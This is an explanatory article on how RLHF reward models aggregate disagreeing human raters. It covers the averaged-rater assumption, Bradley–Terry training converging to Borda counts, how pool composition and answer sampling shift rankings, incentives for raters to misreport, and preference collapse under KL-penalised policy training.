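# Who rates and what a reward model learns: rater pools and the averaged-rater assumption in language model training

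## How human ratings become a single reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer pays people, called raters, to compare or score answers that a model has written. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements by giving any answer a single score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher scores. The method spread because people can usually recognise a good answer even when nobody can write a rule for one.

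A rater pool is the group of people whose judgements go into one dataset. It may have a few dozen members or several thousand, and they disagree with each other fairly often. The reward model still gives each answer a single number. When raters disagree, the meaning of that number depends on who they were and how the developer combined their labels. The standard method ignores both and relies on the averaged-rater assumption, which researchers first made for much simpler tasks.

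### From a prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, and most later accounts of RLHF follow it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced a starting model. The contractors then ranked four to nine candidate answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, each recording which of two answers the rater preferred, and trained the reward model on them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such pairs. In the last step, which involved no human raters, the language model, now called the policy, answered prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the policy's weights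 to raise the scores.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes some teams that ask raters to rank answers, others that ask for scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, and others that ask which of two answers is better. Whatever the format, developers often reduce the results to pairs, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". This discards how much better the chosen answer was, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same record.

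### The formula and the loss

Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to another answer's score.

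Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each record the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose answer a scores 1.2 and answer b scores 0.2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks a. If the rater picks a, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap. If the rater picks b, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a correction nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). With many labels for the same pair, these corrections balance when the predicted probability equals the observed share of labels for a. If that share is 60%, the gap settles at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

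The policy then trains to maximise its average score, minus a charge for moving away from the model it started as. This charge, the KL penalty, takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Its purpose is to stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. For a penalty of strength τ, the best policy has a simple form:

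probability of an answer ∝ (its probability under the starting model) × e^(score / τ).

Under this form, training can turn a modest majority among raters into a much larger one in the model's answers. If the starting model gives only the two answers in the 60/40 pair, with equal probability, the trained policy gives answer a 60% of the time at τ = 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time at τ = 0.1.

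Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It solves the expression above for the score, which gives τ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, and puts this into the same Bradley–Terry loss. The policy's own probabilities then implicitly define a reward model.

### Where the rater drops out

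The reward model's inputs are a prompt and an answer, but not the rater's identity, so raters with firm, opposing views can produce the same scores as an undecided rater. If two raters each judge the same pair fifty times, one always choosing a and the other always choosing b, half the labels favour each answer and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero. One undecided rater who tossed a coin a hundred times would on average produce the same labels and scores. Likewise, a pool in which 60% of raters always choose a and 40% always choose b gives the same result as a pool in which every rater chooses a 60% of the time.

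*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows formally that, in RLHF with anonymous labels, the trained model's impact depends on the data only through the label frequencies for each query, as long as training and deployment draw on the same mix of queries. Nothing else about the raters affects it. Rater identity is one case of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but is not available to the reward model. A rater's expertise or politics would also count, as would an instruction that only some raters received.

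In practice, the loss of information often starts earlier. Ouyang and colleagues report that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor" because of cost. A single label doesn't show what share of the pool would prefer each response, so the network in effect estimates that share from labels on similar pairs. Nobody can later tell from the dataset which of these pairs raters would have disagreed on.

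### The averaged-rater assumption

The assumption behind this procedure can now take a precise form. There is one function r such that, for every rater j in the pool and every pair of answers,

P(rater j prefers a to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)).

The letter j appears only on the left. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the same assumption in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*: RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function that human preferences reflect "up to noise". Liu and colleagues likewise write that all raters share the same preference mechanism in the standard model.

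A looser version of the model lets raters differ in reliability. Each rater gets a number β, and the formula becomes sigmoid(β × (r(a) − r(b))). A careful rater with a high β follows the scores closely, while a careless one with β near zero chooses almost at random. This is useful for some purposes, but as long as β is positive, every rater in the model still ranks the answers in the same order. Like the strict version, it therefore can't represent someone who consistently prefers b when the scores favour a.

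Developers usually build the averaged-rater assumption into an RLHF project without explicitly deciding to, and they do so at several points. The reward model has a single output, and its training set pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them. Expecting raters to be interchangeable, the developer buys one label per pair of responses and spends the savings on more pairs.

When the assumption is false, the loss still has a minimum and the reward model still produces scores, which is probably one reason the assumption got little scrutiny for some years. But the meaning of the scores changes. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, read the preference probability as the proportion of the whole human population that prefers one answer. Under this reading, the formula doesn't describe any individual and raters can disagree, but the scores depend on who is in the rater pool. Liu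 and colleagues consider the central statistical problem to be the choice of target, which could be an average, a subgroup's preferences, each person's own preferences, or some aggregate that is robust to conflict.

### Three quantities that pass for "the average rating"

People who say that a reward model learns "the average rating" may mean any of three quantities. An example with five invented raters, who each score two answers from 1 to 7, shows how these differ.

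| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |

The mean score favours B by 1.4 points because two raters dislike A intensely, so a developer who trains on mean scores rewards B. But 60% of raters prefer A, so the majority label, which records only the winner of the vote, is "A". Training on the five separate comparisons gives A a small lead of 0.41, the same gap as before. Training on the majority label alone treats A's win as if it were unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, however large it gets.

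Standard reward models are fitted to pooled comparisons, so they reflect the share of raters who prefer one answer to another. With more than two answers, they reflect the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to the others. They do not estimate the mean score raters would give an answer, because comparisons don't record how strongly raters felt.

Mean scores are also hard to interpret because people use scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models that 1,500 people from 75 countries rated from 0 to 100. Raj used the output of one shared reward model to predict the scores of 1,394 of these people. Converting reward to score in the same way for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Using a separate conversion for each person, pulled part of the way towards the group's average, reduced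 the error to 23.3 points, which is still large on a 100-point scale. The separate conversions left the predicted order of answers unchanged, so the whole gain came from accounting for how people use the scale rather than which answers they like.

The majority label can also depend on whether inconsistent raters are included. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were. The mean ratings rose, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen these raters out in advance. According to the paper, whether such filtering makes a better reward model is still an open question.

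### Where the assumption came from

The averaged-rater assumption was close to true in the experiments that established the method. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The paper refers to "a human overseer", in the singular, and treats the reward as a hidden factor that explains the overseer's choices, much as the Elo system in chess explains wins by a hidden strength. It also allows a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Because an Atari game has a score, the researchers could replace the contractors with a program that read off the true reward, and two people who disagreed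 about which clip was better could not both be right.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then applied the same formula to a different kind of task, summarizing Reddit posts. Its reward model predicted the log odds that raters would judge one summary better than another. InstructGPT extended the formula to almost anything a customer might type. Lambert and colleagues trace the optimisation methods back to control theory, where a reward function can have a clear definition of success. One of the unstated assumptions of RLHF they list is that a single model can successfully represent the preferences of many users.

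There were good practical reasons to pool raters' labels into a single score. Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise, comparisons are expensive, and pooling lets every label inform every score. The early evidence was also fairly reassuring. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained a reward model on four, it predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels it had trained on. But OpenAI had selected all of these raters partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the test provided little evidence about people outside such a group. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They wrote that aligning to the average rater "may not be desirable" where raters disagree, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group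 when a text disproportionately affects that group.

How reasonable it is to pool ratings also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority of their own as representatives of the public. If raters stand in for the designers, a dissenter has probably misread the instructions. If they supply evidence, averaging cancels individual errors. Stable dissent is a problem for averaging mainly when raters have their own authority. InstructGPT's raters were closest to the first role, since its researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

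### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a reasoning system whose reinforcement learning used nearly 92,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tabular data, with correctness as the reward. Raters' preferences don't affect this kind of reward. The rater pool matters for the rest of training, which covers things a program can't check in this way, such as advice, tone, contested subjects, and the line between a helpful reply and a harmful one.

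AI models now supply some of the judgements. Conitzer and colleagues describe constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses some of them to judge which of two answers is better. Developers then train a reward model on these judgements in the usual way. Human raters no longer make the individual comparisons, but somebody still has to decide who writes the principles.

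Other systems have an AI judge work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, but pooled preferences can still influence the result. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on multimodal models, generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and checks whether each supports the recorded preference. *C2* (2026) trains its judge with a reward for matching the recorded label. If a label hides disagreement among raters, a rubric or judge that reproduces the label hides it too.

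Developers still use direct preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean preferences supplied by people or by models. Cai and Li write that the major companies employ full-time raters and that ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer.

Collecting labels from users widens the rater pool, but it can still involve the averaged-rater assumption. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model, then estimating each user's attentiveness on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (choosing in line with the population's preferences). Suppose the population prefers the stronger model's answers 60% of the time, but one user prefers them only 40% of the time because they like the weaker model's style. An exact fit would require an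 attentiveness of −1, which the scale does not allow, so the best available estimate is 0, and the method would classify this user as careless and discard their labels.

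## What a reward model converges to when its raters disagree

When raters disagree, no set of scores can match every label, and training converges to the scores with the lowest total loss. Those scores depend on the kind of label, the mix of raters, and which answers the developer chose to compare.

The mathematics is simplest when labels are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. No real reward model meets these conditions, but assuming them separates the effect of rater disagreement from the effect of scarce data.

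### Scores converge to the mean

Suppose raters score each answer directly and the developer trains the reward model to minimise squared error. If the raters give an answer the scores y₁ to yₙ and the model gives it r, the loss for that answer is the average of (r − yⱼ)². The slope with respect to r is 2 × (r − the mean score), so the loss is lowest when r equals the mean. For the five raters in the earlier table, the mean is 3.4 for answer A and 4.8 for answer B. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves the general result that when raters report their utilities, meaning how much they value each answer, squared-error training converges to expected utility, the mean over all raters.

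A reward model trained on squared error converges to the mean rating. Training on absolute error gives the median instead, which for the same five raters is 5 for A and 4 for B, so the ranking reverses. With squared error, a rater who scores from 1 to 7 also moves the mean further than one with equally firm views who stays between 3 and 5.

### Comparisons converge to the Borda count

With two answers, training sets the gap between their scores to match the share of comparison labels each one receives. With three or more, it usually can't match every share. Three answers have three pairwise shares, but any two of the gaps between their scores determine the third.

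Write p(a, c) for the share of labels that favour a over c, and suppose the developer samples every pair equally often. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero. For answer a, this means

sum over other answers c of sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over other answers c of p(a, c).

The left side sums a's predicted win rates against the other answers, and the right side sums its actual win rates. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's total, though they may be wrong about any particular pair. Dividing the right side by the number of other answers gives a's Borda count.

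Adding one half to both sides, as if a had tied with itself, makes the left side the same function of the score for every answer. That function rises with the score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. This is Theorem 3.1 of *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell. They add a small penalty on large scores because the loss can otherwise lack a minimum, for example when every rater prefers the same answer.

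*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Early versions assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model, but Theorem 3.1 does not, so it still applies when the averaged-rater assumption is false.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO's implicit reward also ranks answers by Borda count when data is unlimited. DPO therefore increases the probability of the answer with the highest Borda count by the largest factor, but that answer may still be uncommon if the starting model rarely produced it.

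### Group shares act as weights

Pool composition enters through the win rates. If group g supplies a share w_g of the judgements and prefers a to b at the rate p_g(a, b), then

p(a, b) = w₁ × p₁(a, b) + w₂ × p₂(a, b) + …

A response's Borda count is the average rate at which raters prefer it to the alternatives, so the pool's Borda count is a weighted average of the groups' Borda counts. Each group's weight is its share of the judgements. If a tenth of the raters do half of the labelling, their preferences get half of the weight.

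The rewards themselves don't combine this way. Suppose half the labels come from raters who choose a over b 90% of the time, and the other half from raters who are indifferent. Separate reward models would learn gaps of 2.20 and 0, which average 1.10. The pooled rate is 70%, which gives a gap of only 0.85. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of groups, even when each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model.

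Each group's share of the ratings can also vary from one pair to the next. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online textbook on learning from preferences, warns that the effective Borda score depends on who labels which pairs. If a developer sends all medical prompts to nurses, only nurses' ratings count for medical answers, however small a part of the pool they are. A table of the pool's overall demographics would not show this.

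### A worked case: advice on college aid

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with an imagined company whose AI assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives low-income students of information they need to work out how to pay for college.

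*Distributional Preference Learning* suggests a customer base that is 80% high-income but gives no utilities, so the utilities here are illustrative. Low-income students, 20% of the raters, value an answer with the aid information at 10 and one without it at 0. The other 80% value an answer with the information at 0 and one without it at 1. Mean utility is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 with the information and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 without it. A developer who could train on these utilities would reward including the information.

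Now suppose the raters only compare the two answers and always choose the one they value more. The answer that mentions the grant wins 20% of comparisons, so the reward gap is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, a policy trained on this reward with a KL penalty of strength τ = 1 mentions the grant 20% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

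The result changes if raters sometimes choose the answer they value less.

| How raters choose | Comparisons the information wins | Reward gap | Low-income share above which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the answer they value more | 20% | −1.39 | 50% |
| By the Bradley–Terry formula | 42% | −0.34 | 32% |
| By the same formula, with all utilities divided by 10 | 53% | +0.11 | 10% |
| No comparisons: training on utilities | n/a | +1.20 | 9% |

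Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a low-income student with a gap of 10 almost never picks the answer without the information. A high-income student has a gap of only 1 and picks the answer they like less 27% of the time. The labels therefore partly reflect how strongly each group prefers its answer. Dividing the utilities by 10 makes both groups' choices noisier. The sigmoid curve is nearly straight for small gaps, so each group's win rate then departs from 50% almost in proportion to its gap, and the threshold comes close to the one for mean utility.

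More careful raters would therefore make the outcome worse for the low-income students. Developers usually try to remove noise from their labels, which in this example moves the result closer to a count of how many raters prefer each response. But with noisy labels, the developer needs many more of them to tell a 53% win rate from an even split.

The case for including the information assumes that a low-income student's 10 and a high-income student's 1 are on a common scale, and that assumption needs to be justified. Hidden income also matters because if students' prompts revealed their family's income, a reward model could learn to favour the information for some prompts and not for others. A single score would then no longer have to cover both groups.

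### Why Borda is not majority rule

With two answers, the one with the higher Borda count is the one that most labels favour, but with three answers a reward model can fail to follow the majority.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them as B, C, A. Each cell in the table gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

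| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. B still has a higher Borda count than A, because everyone prefers B to C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A. The reward model would therefore predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If C is left out, A beats B with 60%.

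Borda voting is known to sometimes miss a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the properties that standard RLHF objectives inherit. Shirali and colleagues prove only that DPO gives larger boosts to answers with higher Borda scores. Stanford describes the boosts as proportional to the scores, but with these numbers and τ = 1, DPO would boost B 1.36 times as much as A, although B's Borda count is only 1.17 times A's.

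How a developer combines labels can change which answer ranks first. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the developer collects many labels for each pair and keeps only the majority label, training follows the Copeland rule. This rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. Training on the individual labels from the same raters puts B first.

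Majority preferences don't always produce a ranking. If a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three Borda counts are one half, so the reward model scores the answers equally and predicts an even split on every pair.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with deeper but narrower support. It tends to pick a compromise and rank divisive answers lower. This may suit an assistant that serves a broad public, but critics have long objected that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

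Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse tastes, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium, but medium has the highest Borda count. The effect is small if raters choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, since medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons. If raters always choose the summary they value more, medium wins 67%.

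### The answers sampled for comparison

When the developer samples some answers more often than others, the Borda count becomes an average weighted by how often each competing answer appears. In the example with A, B and C, B outscores A when C makes up more than 20% of the sampled answers, and A outscores B when C makes up less. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so C's frequency can decide whether A or B wins even if no rater considers C a serious option.

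A language model usually writes the candidate answers, and Halpern and colleagues note that its samples tend to cluster around a few distinct answers in many different wordings. The number of wordings of each answer can change which one wins. If the model writes A in three ways, B in two and C in one, C is a sixth of the sample and A wins. If it writes each in one way, C is a third of the sample and B wins. Removing exact copies doesn't solve this, since the wordings differ. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others in the sample, but it requires a definition of how similar two answers are.

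Shirali and colleagues construct a case with a much lower threshold. It has two equally common types of user and three answers, with mean utilities of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sample, DPO favours the second answer, which has the highest mean. At 4%, DPO favours the first. More data would not help, because what DPO converges to depends on how often each answer is sampled.

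The same paper looked for such reversals in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. It treated each question's response options as competing answers, estimated each group's utilities from how often its members chose each option, and calculated the Borda ranking that comparisons would produce if the options were sampled at different frequencies. For 306 questions (20%), some departure from equal sampling changed the ranking, and for 136 questions some departure changed the top choice. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

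One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the third of four options had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of each political group. "Not at all likely", the first preference of Republicans, had the highest mean utility. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner.

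These are survey options rather than chatbot answers, and the utilities depend on a model of how people choose. The ranking held under every sampling scheme for four fifths of the questions. It changed under at least one scheme for the remaining fifth, which is enough to make it worth documenting how a developer generates candidate answers as well as who is in the rater pool.

### When disagreement does no harm

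Raters can disagree in many ways without changing how a reward model ranks answers. Each rater's utility for an answer is the pool's mean utility for that answer plus the rater's own deviation from it. By Theorem 3.2 of *Distributional Preference Learning*, comparison training ranks answers by mean utility if the deviations for different answers are independent and follow the same distribution. The distribution must also meet a technical condition, which common ones such as the normal and the uniform do.

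Under these conditions, an answer with a higher mean is more likely to beat any given rival, so it also has a higher Borda count. These conditions fit raters who misread things at random, or whose moods vary from one answer to the next.

The college-aid example breaks both conditions. The answer with the information has deviations from its mean of +8 for low-income students and −2 for the rest. The answer without it has deviations of −0.8 and +0.2. The first set is ten times as wide as the second, and a student's deviation for one answer determines their deviation for the other. Disagreements that follow group lines will often have this form, because the same fact about a rater affects how they value several answers.

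An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the conditions hold. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters could result from random mistakes or from groups of raters who consistently disagree with each other. To distinguish these causes, a developer would need to know which labels came from the same person.

A reward model can also rank answers differently from their means even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher mean in every pair. The proof of Proposition 3.3 in the same paper gives an example with three answers. Answer a has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Answer b has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and answer c has a value of 2 for everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority preferences follow that order. Yet b's Borda count is 0.65 and a's is 0.6, because 90% of raters prefer b to c while only 60% prefer a to c. The reward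 model therefore ranks b first, although a's mean is more than twice as high.

Outside the ideal case, a reward model may contradict even a preference that all raters share. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward is a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank b above a although every rater prefers a. Later work extended the result to richer classes of reward model. These proofs show that such cases exist, but they don't show how often they occur in practice.

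### What comparisons cannot reveal

*Distributional Preference Learning* shows in Theorem 3.4 that no algorithm can, in general, recover expected utility from comparisons, however much data it has. The proof uses two answers, a and b, and two imagined populations of raters who all value a at 0. In the first population, half the raters value b at 3 and half at −1, so b's mean is 1. In the second, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so its mean is −1. When raters choose without noise, both populations split evenly between a and b. Because the data are identical, an algorithm must give the same scores for both populations, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

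Noise in the raters' choices reveals something about how much they care, but the problem remains. If the students in the college-aid example choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, including the information wins 42% of comparisons. A pool of identical students who each valued the information at 0.34 less than its absence would produce the same rate. Expected utility favours including the information in the first pool and leaving it out in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem arises more generally, for any continuous model of choice with at least two types of rater, as long as the labels are anonymous.

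Proposition 3.5 in *Distributional Preference Learning* shows that comparisons measure an answer's Borda count, which equals its average percentile among raters. An answer's percentile for one rater is the share of answers that the rater values less, with ties counted as half. Expected utility instead averages the raw values. A percentile can't exceed 100, so a rater's top answer counts the same whether they prefer it slightly or vastly to the next one. If each rater's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, percentiles flatten out at both ends, so strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in expected utility.

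The same paper checked the prediction in a small simulation, with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, every rater valued an answer at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued it at twice its number and half at zero, so expected utility still equalled the number. Standard training learned scores that closely followed the Borda count rather than expected utility. Under the Borda count, an answer just below 0.8 scores about 0.9, while the answer at 1, which has the highest expected utility, scores only 0.55.

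Whether it is bad to discount strong preferences depends on whose preferences they are. In the college-aid example, discounting them hurts people with a real need. But Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Under expected utility, a small group strongly attached to an abusive or false answer could outweigh a large majority mildly opposed to it. The Borda count limits each person's influence. Siththaranjan et al. propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of utilities for each answer, partly so that developers can find answers where such conflicts arise.

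Shirali and colleagues defend the mean as the target when one policy must serve everyone. Comparisons fix each user type's rewards only up to a constant, and they prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group, for example, gives a ranking that does. Weighting each user equally seems natural to them, but they acknowledge that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and that this is a social question, not a technical one.

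Reaching that target requires some information about the raters. At a minimum, the developer can record which pairs of labels came from the same person, then use them to estimate how much the gap in reward between two answers varies across raters and correct DPO's loss for that variation. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest mean reward. The correction is an approximation, and it worked better when applied more strongly than the theory suggested.

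If every type of rater labels each pair, training only on the pairs where all the types agree recovers their mean utility exactly, up to a constant factor. This is very wasteful because it discards every pair on which they disagree. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds that a unanimous panel favours a over b equal the sum of the members' utility gaps, which is the mean gap times the size of the panel.

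If each panel has one low-income and four high-income students, the gaps sum to 10 − 4 = 6, so the mean gap is 1.2, which matches the difference between 2.0 and 0.8. Only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. To use the disagreements, a developer has to train separate reward models first and then average them.

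The exact method was also tested on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Although its target was wrong in principle, a standard reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the mean reward. The exact method raised this to 93.9%. With DPO, it raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains required resampling each panel's labels until the panel agreed, which would be expensive with human raters.

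### The incentive to misreport

If raters know that their labels determine a shared outcome, they may get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* raises this as a consequence of the link to Borda voting, where this incentive is well known.

In the example with A, B and C, B wins even though 60% of raters like A best. Those raters can't raise A's Borda count, because they already choose A in every comparison that includes it. But they can lower B's by lying about one kind of pair, choosing C over B although they prefer B. If more than 20% of the pool does this, which is more than a third of A's supporters, B's Borda count falls below 0.6 and A wins.

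Training on mean scores instead gives raters a reason to exaggerate. If the three raters in the earlier table who slightly preferred A give it a 7 and B a 1, A's mean rises to 4.6 and B's falls to 3.0. If the other two also go to the extremes, B's mean rises only to 3.4 and A still wins. Once everyone exaggerates, the scores record little more than which answer each rater prefers, and lose the information about strength of preference that made them attractive.

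Switching to another voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule that picks one of three or more possible winners either gives one voter complete control or can reward a voter for misreporting.

It is unclear how much the incentive to label strategically matters in practice. *Distributional Preference Learning* takes the incentive from voting theory and doesn't test it on raters, and Stanford mentions strategic labelling only as a possibility. To manipulate the result, a rater would need to care how the trained model behaves and have some idea of how others were voting and which answers would appear. Contractors paid for each label seldom have much reason to try. Users who rate answers in a chatbot they rely on have more reason, especially if an organised group can tell them which answers to mark down.

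## How much the average can cost, in theory

When a reward model ranks answers badly, the loss to users also depends on the policy, because policy training turns gaps between scores into differences in how often users see each answer. Since 2024, several theoretical papers have tried to bound that loss. Some conclude that RLHF can go badly wrong when raters disagree, and others that it does about as well as any method could, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

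### Preference collapse

With a weak KL penalty, policy training can turn a 60/40 majority for answer A over answer B into 98/2, as in the earlier example. With no KL penalty, the best policy gives A every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer A. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for cases where the trained model virtually disregards a minority preference.

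The reward model is not at fault here, since its scores reproduce the 60/40 split exactly. The change happens in policy training, and the formula for the best policy shows how:

odds of A under the policy = (odds of A under the starting model) × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/τ).

| Share of A from the starting model | Share of A after training, τ = 1 | Share of A after training, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
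| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

Only the cell with an even start and τ = 1 matches the raters. A small τ exaggerates the raters' majority, while a starting model that already favours one answer biases the result toward that answer. Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with the starting model. In the top row, this bias nearly eliminates the answer most raters prefer, so collapse doesn't always favour the majority.

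To see how lopsided starting models are, they drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models from Meta, and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect the cause is length, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so each extra word lowers it. But the test compares exact wordings, and even a model that often writes long answers gives any particular long answer a tiny probability. The test therefore probably overstates how strongly the models favor one kind of answer over another.

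The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^score, regardless of the starting model, so a pool of raters split 60/40 produces a policy with the same split. But the KL penalty had also kept the text fluent. Without it, OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. A second version therefore applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. This version brought the policy 29% closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did for Llama-2-7B, and 41% closer for OPT-1.3B. Because the reward model is the standard of comparison, any error in its scores carries over.

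It isn't obvious that a policy should match the raters' split. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and each user gets one answer. A policy that always gives A pleases 60% of users, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Matching the split pleases fewer users on average, but it gives each member of the minority a 40% chance of getting the answer they prefer. That may be fair for restaurant recommendations, but it is a poor way to handle a factual question that 40% of raters got wrong.

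### Distortion as a measure of the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether RLHF makes users well off on average, a more basic question than whether minorities get their share. They measure a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

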